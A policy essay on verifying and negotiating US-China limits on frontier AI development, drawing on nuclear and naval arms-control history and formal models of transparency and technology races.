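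The sceptics also argue that no government would open its data centres to a rival. Lawfare has published a reply based on cryptography, in which one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. The other party would learn, for instance, that a training run stayed below a limit, but not what the model was for. Daley, who is more cautious, cites recent work that measures and reduces leaks of private information in six narrow tasks, but he thinks it is still conjecture that the approach would hold against a hostile state.

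Daley's larger worry is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. He warns that access that shows compliance can also expose secrets, and that AI that improves monitoring also improves spying, because it can infer more from the same records. He also warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is adequate, since politicians decide that, as they did in 1963. These problems reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

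A less demanding agreement is one way to slow this cycle. Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them, with no cap on what either could build. An undetected run would still matter, but less than under a cap, because the rival could keep developing its own models. He admits that a country that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

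The sceptics are partly right. None of these methods measures capability directly, and the tests that would do so are still unreliable. Research on algorithms can consist of notes and small experiments, so chip counts and power meters would miss much of it, and probably only informants or spies would find it. Even for large training runs, detection may come too late. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". A state can dismantle a missile that inspectors find, but it may not be able to recover every copy of a model. Verification of an AI agreement would therefore have to detect a run while it was still under way, which is a harder standard than most nuclear treaties had to meet.

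Verification takes a long time to prepare. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international panel of seismologists and other specialists, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to begin similar work on AI in much shorter cycles, through parallel national or unofficial exercises if necessary, before their governments settle on rival numbers. Panda also wants technical work to start while an agreement still looks unlikely, but he notes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

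## Why transparency can harm the state that grants it

An inspector who enters a missile factory to look for forbidden missiles also sees the permitted ones. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this exposure is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle have negotiated the same balance of power for much less. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse inspections that could dispel that fear.

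### The least and the most transparency

In the basic version of the theory, state B could arm, and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. B will keep an agreement only if A is likely enough to detect cheating and punish it.
2. The access that lets A detect cheating also teaches A other things about B, some of them useful in a war or an arms race.
3. A will keep the agreement only while that is worth more to it than exploiting what it has learned.
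4. So if deterring B takes more access than B can safely give, no agreement is possible.

As a simplification, let t be the probability that A detects a violation in time, and treat it as a measure of how open B is. Then t_min is the least openness that deters B from cheating, and t_max is the most that B can allow before A would do better to break the agreement. An agreement is possible only if

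t_min ≤ t_max

Coe and Vaynman derive their two thresholds from a bargaining game with no fixed end, but a simpler calculation shows how they interact. The least transparency that deters B from cheating is t_min = G / (G + L), where G is B's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught. The most transparency B can grant before A abandons the agreement is t_max. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to A, and attacking or out-arming a closed B is worth 4. Complete openness would add 10 to the value of attacking, and partial openness would add proportionately less. A keeps the agreement as long as 4 + 10t is no more than 10, so t_max is 0.6. If B's gain from successful cheating equals its loss from being caught, t_min is 0.5 and the two can agree. If the gain is four times the loss, t_min is 0.8 and they can't. But if negotiators redesign the inspections so that complete openness adds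 only 7 to the value of attacking, t_max rises to about 0.86 and an agreement is possible again.

Inspectors are unnecessary if A's own satellites and spies already reach t_min. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement monitored this way a closed deal, and one that depends on the other side's cooperation an open deal.

In the model, agreement fails because A can't credibly promise not to use what it learns from inspections, which is different from rivals simply not trusting each other. If inspections had no side effects, the model would always allow an agreement, however much B wanted to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn at once that B was arming and could respond just as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying one. A state with no intention of cheating may therefore have a good reason to keep inspectors out,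 and its rival may well take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

The result assumes that B can arm only a little before A has a chance to react, and that A responds as well under an agreement as it would have without one. These assumptions may not hold for AI. A country that had stopped its frontier development to comply might have lost staff and momentum, and would then respond more slowly than if it had never signed. In that case, fear of cheating could prevent an agreement even if monitoring detected cheating perfectly and revealed nothing else.

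### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors had good reason to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They had good reason to question the Special Security Office too, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

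Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no weapons programmes. Its search also showed that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have settled the question. The Iraqi case is very good evidence that a state may refuse inspectors even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. It is weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered the regime. A 1998 law had made removing Saddam's government a stated aim of American policy, so perhaps no inspection report would have satisfied Washington.

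The evidence from the 1920s and 1930s concerns which weapons the great powers managed to limit. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could see them, and the naval treaties limited them without inspections. Useful limits on armies and air forces needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and conscription could rapidly turn civilians into soldiers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its stores. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and inspections would have given the French reason to doubt the guarantee. A state may therefore have reason to hide its weakness from friends as well as enemies. The United States similarly worried about what Japan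 might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman also mention that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and checked the ban without inspectors. That ban, which was never adopted, would have meant giving up civilian motor vehicles. A ban on every large AI data centre would similarly give up civilian uses in exchange for verification without inspectors.

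Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspections on their territory, but they reached no agreement. By 1972 satellites could photograph launchers, and SALT I limited them without inspectors. Satellites weren't enough for the INF Treaty, because the missiles it covered sat on launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves, and the final treaty confined continuous monitoring to one plant in each country.

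In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation, and that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening the country much. Coe and Vaynman interpret this change as a more accurate estimate of the danger. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted an agreement by then, and people who want an agreement tend to find its risks acceptable. The evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

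The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries. The theory is therefore relevant to the most expensive cases, but that doesn't mean fear of disclosure caused all of that spending. The comparison between ships and aircraft is probably the most useful for AI, because the same governments, in the same years, limited ships, which they could monitor from outside, but failed to limit aircraft, which they couldn't.

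### What an inspector would learn about AI

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, transparency can harm the state that grants it in two ways, because what a rival learns may help it win an arms race or win a war. For AI, the information may help the rival catch up or help it strike. The table gives rough ratings for a data centre that trains frontier models.

| What an inspector might learn | Does it help a rival catch up? | Does it help a rival strike? |
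|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | A little: it shows how large a programme the rival has to match | Somewhat: it shows which sites matter most |
| Model weights | Greatly: a copy of the weights is a copy of the model | Somewhat: the rival can search the copy for flaws and use them against systems that run on it |
| Training methods | Greatly: a good method improves later models too | Hardly |
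| Military uses | Somewhat: it shows which applications work | Greatly: it shows what the armed forces depend on |
| Location, power supply and layout | Hardly | Greatly: it provides targets for bombs, sabotage or cyberattack |

Location is the least secret item on the list, because satellites can already find a building that uses as much electricity as a town. The layout is more sensitive, since it would show an attacker where the cooling pumps are. The superpowers told each other where their missiles were, but those missiles were in hardened silos, and each side had others on submarines that nobody could find. A data centre is an ordinary building that can't move. If governments come to see a few such buildings as decisive, they may be less willing to share floor plans than they were to disclose missile sites.

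Weights and training methods have no good equivalent in the missile treaties. An inspector who saw a missile might learn something about its design but couldn't take home a working copy. In the theory, a state that feels threatened can limit the damage by withdrawing access. That would not recover stolen weights, so even a short period of openness could seriously harm a state that has something worth copying.

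Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country with a free press whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies with no part in security, because few state secrets share a building with the thing being inspected. American data centres belong to such companies, but a frontier AI company's most valuable secrets are in the same building as its chips. The Chinese government conceals more about its country, so inspectors there would probably learn more that was new to them. Civilian and military work may also share chips, a mixture that Vaynman and Volpe consider the hardest setting for arms control.

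How much an inspector learns depends on what the agreement limits. Counting chips and checking cables reveals the size and layout of a site but not the model weights. Confirming what a training run was for, or whether researchers have found a better algorithm, requires looking at code, data and results. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore implies that governments should find it much easier to agree to limit large clusters of chips than research, just as they agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. But advances in research make limits on chips go out of date.

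### How inspectors can learn less

Better intelligence gathering lets states detect more violations without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping explain why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Satellites can find large data centres, as they found missile silos, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

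Inspectors can also use equipment that checks one fact and reveals nothing else. The scanner that American inspectors used outside the Soviet missile factory showed whether a container held a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. For AI, Daley considers chips that use cryptography to prove how they have been used while keeping the training process secret.

Neither side has much reason to trust such a device if the other supplied it. The host fears that it records more than it displays, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged its answers. For warhead detectors, one partial remedy is to build several identical copies, take some apart at random, and use the rest. This is harder with a modern chip, which has billions of parts too small to see. Even accurate answers can reveal too much when combined. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about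 a million possibilities, so an agreement would have to limit which questions inspectors may ask and how often.

The least technical remedy is to limit inspectors' access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover equipment, switch off computer screens and remove papers before inspectors enter a sensitive site, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a hole in the agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused an agreement that covered the bases, because the United States could have used inspections there to choose targets.

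Random sampling usually reduces how much a host must reveal, because inspectors who repeat a small share of a training run are likely to catch a false record. But this protects the host only if its secrets are spread across the run. The training code may be the same in every interval, so the first sample could reveal the whole method. The repeated computation would therefore have to run on equipment that shows inspectors the result but not the code.

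In theory, neutral inspectors could remove the conflict by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Daley's version for AI is a secretariat that the parties govern jointly. It would receive a narrow set of authenticated records on chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for limited access if something looked wrong. But a state's intelligence service can still exploit neutral inspectors, as American intelligence did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would be an even better target for spies, because it would have access to the methods of every leading developer. It would also have to recruit from a small group of experts, most of whom have worked for one of the companies under inspection.

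### Sharing safety technology with a rival

States have sometimes given their rivals sensitive technology on purpose. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States has helped rivals with nuclear safety and security. This help includes permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from firing a warhead without authority. A rival's unauthorised launch would be a disaster for both countries, so both gain if the rival has good locks. But explaining a lock in detail can reveal how the warhead around it works, and a rival that trusts its locks may feel able to keep more weapons ready to fire.

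Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. Officials can share a simple safety idea in a conversation or a speech, and in the early 1960s American officials let Moscow know the principle behind the coded locks. More complex systems require engineers from both countries to work together for long periods, which reveals much more. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together this way in the 1990s, after their scientists had built some trust, and improved the security of Russian warheads and nuclear material.

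The same approach failed with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when cooperation began, the United States was ahead in every part of the nuclear field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. Such a large gap makes it easy to help, but also easy to describe that help as giving away secrets. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s and stopped a few years later, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. With Pakistan, after 2001, the United States paid for training and physical security but did not share its warhead locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

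Official American–Chinese work on nuclear security has since broken down. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, blames strategic competition. Experts from the two countries still met on 28 and 29 July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

Ding's pattern suggests that rivals could start with tests for dangerous behaviour and accident reports, which can be shared as documents. Helping a rival monitor its most capable model would mean working with the model itself, which few developers would allow. Safety techniques can also improve a product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research and became a large part of what made chatbots useful. Sharing safety techniques without also sharing capability may therefore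 be harder with AI than with a warhead lock.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress calms a race

Even if a rival couldn't exploit what it learns, knowing how far each side has progressed might make both sides more or less reckless. Two formal models address this.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

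Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader with a large lead can afford to be careful, while one with a small lead cuts safety to stay in front. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for two teams:

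| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Their paper is best known for concluding that more information means more danger. In the model, complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge, but it is also the least realistic condition now, since developers have a fair idea of what they can do. A transparency agreement would move the parties from knowing only their own capability to knowing each other's as well. This is safer when enmity is fairly low and skill counts for little compared with risk-taking. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, it reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

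In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A lead of 0.2 gives the stronger state a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88 per cent chance if m is 10. Higher decisiveness usually means more risk, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. It also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, which has high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Two closely matched states that can see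 each other have little to gain from recklessness when luck matters a lot, and much more to gain when a tiny lead decides the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The risk is higher in these races because a state that takes precautions slows only itself down but shares the safety benefit with its rivals. AI development is probably closer to this kind of race, because developers that come second still release their models.

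Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable information might have prevented this. Yet by 1961 Washington knew that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and this doesn't seem to have slowed its build-up. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. They also present South Africa's secret bomb programme as a case of a small gap between rivals, which is an odd choice because South Africa built six bombs while the superpowers had tens of thousands. The space race fits better. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then put its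 own satellite in orbit within four months.

For AI, the results suggest that publishing each side's exact progress would be most dangerous when the United States and China are nearly level and both think a small lead will last. Daley proposes that each country declare its large training runs in advance to reduce surprise, which would reveal some of that information. He assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, which is roughly the low-decisiveness case in which openness helps. If that assumption is wrong, the declarations could speed up the race.

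Neither model includes an agreement, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can have a different effect when states can make one, because each can then make its own restraint conditional on the other's. Showing compliance also requires less disclosure than showing progress. A device that reports only that no run has exceeded the limit doesn't reveal who is ahead, and it gives away few secrets. A leader might even share some knowledge in exchange for restraint, as in *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager that describes pacts in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

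## Negotiating from parity, from ahead and from behind

A pact of that kind would be a bargain between unequal states, which many people doubt is possible. They think rivals accept limits only at rough parity. If so, the United States and China will not agree to limit frontier AI until the country that is behind catches up, which gives it a strong reason to hurry.

### Three meanings of parity

Parity can mean equal numbers, as when New START set the same warhead limit for the United States and Russia. It can mean equal overall strength, where an advantage in one kind of weapon makes up for a disadvantage in another. It can also mean mutual vulnerability, where each side could do unacceptable damage to the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

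A state can have one kind of parity without the others. If two states have 1,000 missiles each, but one keeps them on hidden submarines and the other in silos that its rival can destroy, their numbers are equal and their vulnerability is not. A state with a much smaller arsenal can also make a larger rival vulnerable. The number of warheads that would reach the attacker in retaliation is

N × s × (1 − d)

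where N is the size of the arsenal, s is the share that survives the attack, and d is the share of the survivors that missile defences stop. The table uses published estimates of total stocks but invented percentages. It assumes that a tenth of the warheads survive, and it ignores the fact that not all of them could reach the other country.

| Arsenal | Warheads | Share stopped by defences | Warheads that arrive |
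|---|---|---|---|
| China in 2019 | 290 | 50% | about 15 |
| China in 2026 | 620 | 50% | 31 |
| China in 2026, against better defences | 620 | 90% | about 6 |
| United States in 2026 | 5,042 | 50% | about 252 |

Thirty-one warheads could destroy a country's largest cities, so in this example the United States and China are mutually vulnerable even though one arsenal is eight times the size of the other. But if American defences stopped 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, China would need an arsenal of 3,100 warheads for 31 to get through.

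Two countries could have equally capable AI models while one has five times as many chips and can run five times as many copies. The idea of mutual vulnerability is harder to apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. A state with fewer warheads can decide that it has enough, but a state that is behind in AI may never reach that point, which would make the gap more important than it was with nuclear weapons.

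### The claim that only equals agree

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A freeze keeps each side's relative position as it is.
2. The follower sees a freeze as permanent inferiority, so it refuses.
3. The leader won't give up an advantage, so it refuses equal limits.
4. When the two sides are equal, a freeze costs neither of them its position, and both save money and run less risk.
5. So rivals agree only when they are equal.

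The Carnegie Endowment (2020) argued that Beijing could accept parity in nuclear warheads but Washington could not, so an agreement between them limiting only nuclear weapons was effectively impossible.

The argument leaves out what each side expects to happen without an agreement. A follower that expects to fall further behind may welcome a freeze, and a leader that expects to lose its lead may prefer equal limits now to being behind later.

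A simple model shows how much this matters. Measure the follower's strength as its share of the two sides' combined forces. Let f be the share that the follower expects to have if the race continues, and l the share that the leader expects the follower to have. To avoid the cost and danger of a race, the follower would give up c₁ of this share and the leader c₂. The follower then accepts any share of at least f − c₁, and the leader accepts any follower's share up to l + c₂. An agreement is possible if

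f − l ≤ c₁ + c₂

In this model, whether two sides can agree depends on the shares they expect to end up with and how much each would give up to avoid a race, not on the present balance of forces. Suppose the follower has 30 per cent, both sides expect that to continue, and each would give up 5 points to avoid a race. Any share for the follower between 25 and 35 per cent suits both, so they can agree to freeze what they have. If the follower instead expects to reach 50 per cent and the leader expects the follower to fall to 20, the follower wants at least 45 per cent and the leader offers at most 25, so they can't agree. Two equal states can also fail to agree if each expects to reach 60 per cent, because each will then want at least 55.

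The model assumes that both sides would keep the agreement and that one number captures what they care about. Even so, it offers an alternative to the claim that agreement requires parity. If that claim is right, unequal rivals should fail to agree. If expectations matter more, they should agree when they foresee roughly the same future, or when they fear the race enough to overlook their different expectations.

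### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary.

The offer grew out of a report that the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal had overseen that spring, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading technical author. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. In an attempt to create parity where none existed, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold them all and the rivals would be roughly level if the scheme collapsed.

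Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also reduced the authority's role and left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

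Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources and ended with the United States giving up its bombs, which it could go on making for most of the time in between. Gromyko's began with the United States giving up its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its atomic research and about its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call Baruch's order a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop partway, having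 given up very little.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which probably mattered less. As Acheson and others pointed out, if a great power broke an atomic treaty, the real sanction would be the threat of war, which no veto could prevent. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal.

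The two governments had different expectations of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most American officials were more confident. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the technical skill. Stalin thought he could catch up, or compensate with larger armies in the meantime. He was closer to the truth, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

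In the model's terms, f was far above l. Neither side was willing to give up much to avoid a race, either. Stalin doesn't seem to have feared one, and few American policymakers looked more than a decade ahead.

A country that is ahead can also consider attacking or threatening its rival before its advantage disappears. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet atomic programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war. But the American atomic monopoly was a weaker bargaining position than it looked from outside. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs, did not know where to aim them, and had sent most of its army home. Officials had reason to fear that talks on international control would reveal how few bombs there were.

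Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes all pushed toward it. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their country's survival. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs to counter the Soviet army in Europe. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran destroyed what trust there was, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

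Zaidi and Dafoe list five very different histories in which control might have succeeded. In one, the superpowers are equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find. In another, the Soviet Union accepts junior status and the two sides agree without parity. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore treat parity as one of several possible routes. They also warn that Soviet sources are limited and that this is a single case, which careful archival work cannot change.

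A 2025 study of nuclear history by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, puts more weight on the terms of the offer. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. Their lesson for AI is that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. This is surely true, but it doesn't show that a fairer proposal would have worked in 1946, because Stalin would probably have refused that too, or that states always reject unfair proposals.

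### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

Twenty-five years earlier, Japan had accepted an agreement that formally allowed it a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed limiting American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The final limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan.

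The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's under a 70 per cent ratio, but 1.67 times under a 60 per cent ratio, which by their estimate was enough to win.

American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10:6.5 if they couldn't get 10:7. As a last resort they could accept 10:6, but they should ask for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific in return. Once Hughes knew this, he had no reason to offer more than 10:6, and Japan accepted that ratio.

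Both governments disliked the alternative to a treaty, so there was a range of bargains that both could accept. The famous codebreaking explains only where in that range they ended up. The navy was taking nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget. The head of the delegation, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, believed that Japan could never outbuild American industry, so without a treaty its fleet would shrink relative to America's. Hughes offered to scrap 30 large warships, but 15 of them were unfinished and Congress was reluctant to pay for them, so the lead he was trading away might never have materialized.

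Britain's position fits the parity claim even less well. Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century, and it accepted equality with the United States because the Americans could afford to overtake it.

Japan got its freeze on fortifications. The United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain agreed to the same for Hong Kong, which made it much harder for either navy to fight near Japan. One could reasonably describe this as giving Japan rough equality where it mattered, in the western Pacific. But anyone who defends the parity claim this way is choosing the kind of parity after seeing the result, and a claim that can always be defended like this doesn't predict much.

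The ratio became a grievance in Japan. Yardley revealed his work in a 1931 book that sold very well there and embarrassed the government that had signed the treaty. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and when the other powers refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The unequal terms had not prevented an agreement, but they gave its opponents an easy argument.

### SALT I and the demand for equality

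In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, a history of the failed 1946 negotiations. Its foreword expressed the hope that understanding why they failed would help the United States prepare for its next round of talks with Moscow. The two superpowers had just concluded SALT I, which set strikingly unequal numerical limits.

| Missile launchers under SALT I | United States | Soviet Union |
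|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could replace old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines, but the totals stayed the same. The Soviet Union could have 38 per cent more launchers than the United States.

President Nixon accepted this because the United States was ahead in things the agreement did not cover. It had roughly three times as many long-range bombers and, with multiple warheads on its missiles, more than twice as many warheads overall. It also had bases close to Soviet territory. Nobody could add these up precisely, which may have helped, since each government could tell its generals that it had done well.

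The trend in launcher numbers also mattered. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union had added more than 200 land-based ones a year in the late 1960s. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued that the freeze stopped a Soviet programme without stopping any American one. Soviet leaders worried about American missile defences, which the companion treaty restricted. Together, the two agreements preserved each country's existing ability to destroy the other.

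The two sides had parity in overall strength and vulnerability but not in numbers, which many members of Congress found hard to accept. Senator Henry Jackson won approval for a resolution asking that no future treaty limit the United States to forces inferior to the Soviet Union's. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined 2,400 missiles and bombers, and this equal limit became the basis of SALT II.

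The Senate ratified the anti-missile treaty and both houses approved the unequal freeze on launchers, but the Senate never ratified SALT II, which set equal ceilings. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan at the end of 1979 ended SALT II's already poor chances, so its failure doesn't show that equality was a handicap. The demand for equal numbers came mostly from domestic politics. Voters can easily compare the freeze's limits of 1,710 and 2,358 launchers, but few can say how many silos a bomber is worth.

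### Bargaining with missiles that did not exist

People who think a state should build first and negotiate afterwards often cite the INF Treaty. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe. The United States had no comparable missile there. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime.

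In November 1981 President Reagan proposed to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of that kind. Moscow refused to give up hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of a plan. The following summer, the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

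Talks resumed in 1985, and the 1987 treaty required both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered. The Soviet Union, which was ahead, destroyed 1,846, more than twice the 846 that the United States destroyed. If the parity claim were right, a leader would not have agreed to this.

The larger Soviet cut is easier to understand in terms of vulnerability than numbers. The SS-20 could not reach the United States, but the new American missiles could hit the Soviet Union, the fastest of them in about ten minutes from West Germany. Without a deal, Moscow kept a one-sided advantage in Europe before 1983, but afterwards it had to live with a threat to its own territory. Accepting the larger cut removed that threat.

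The deployment probably helped bring about the treaty, but the evidence is less clear than people who cite the example suggest. The deployment first ended the talks, and the treaty came four years later. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power with his own reasons for wanting an agreement, including the cost of the arms race. The same method had already failed with multiple warheads, which the United States built first and never traded away.

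### China and the two larger arsenals

China is arguably the best present-day test of the parity claim. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, against 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. During the Cold War, China's smaller arsenal hardly mattered to negotiators. As the Quincy Institute notes, China and the other smaller nuclear powers usually stayed out of the agreements but kept forces too small to undermine the limits.

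Washington no longer accepts that arrangement. Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, has called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026). The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports Beijing's answer. A foreign ministry spokesman said in February that China's nuclear strength was nowhere near the American level, and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was "neither fair nor reasonable". In October a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, added that it was also not possible.

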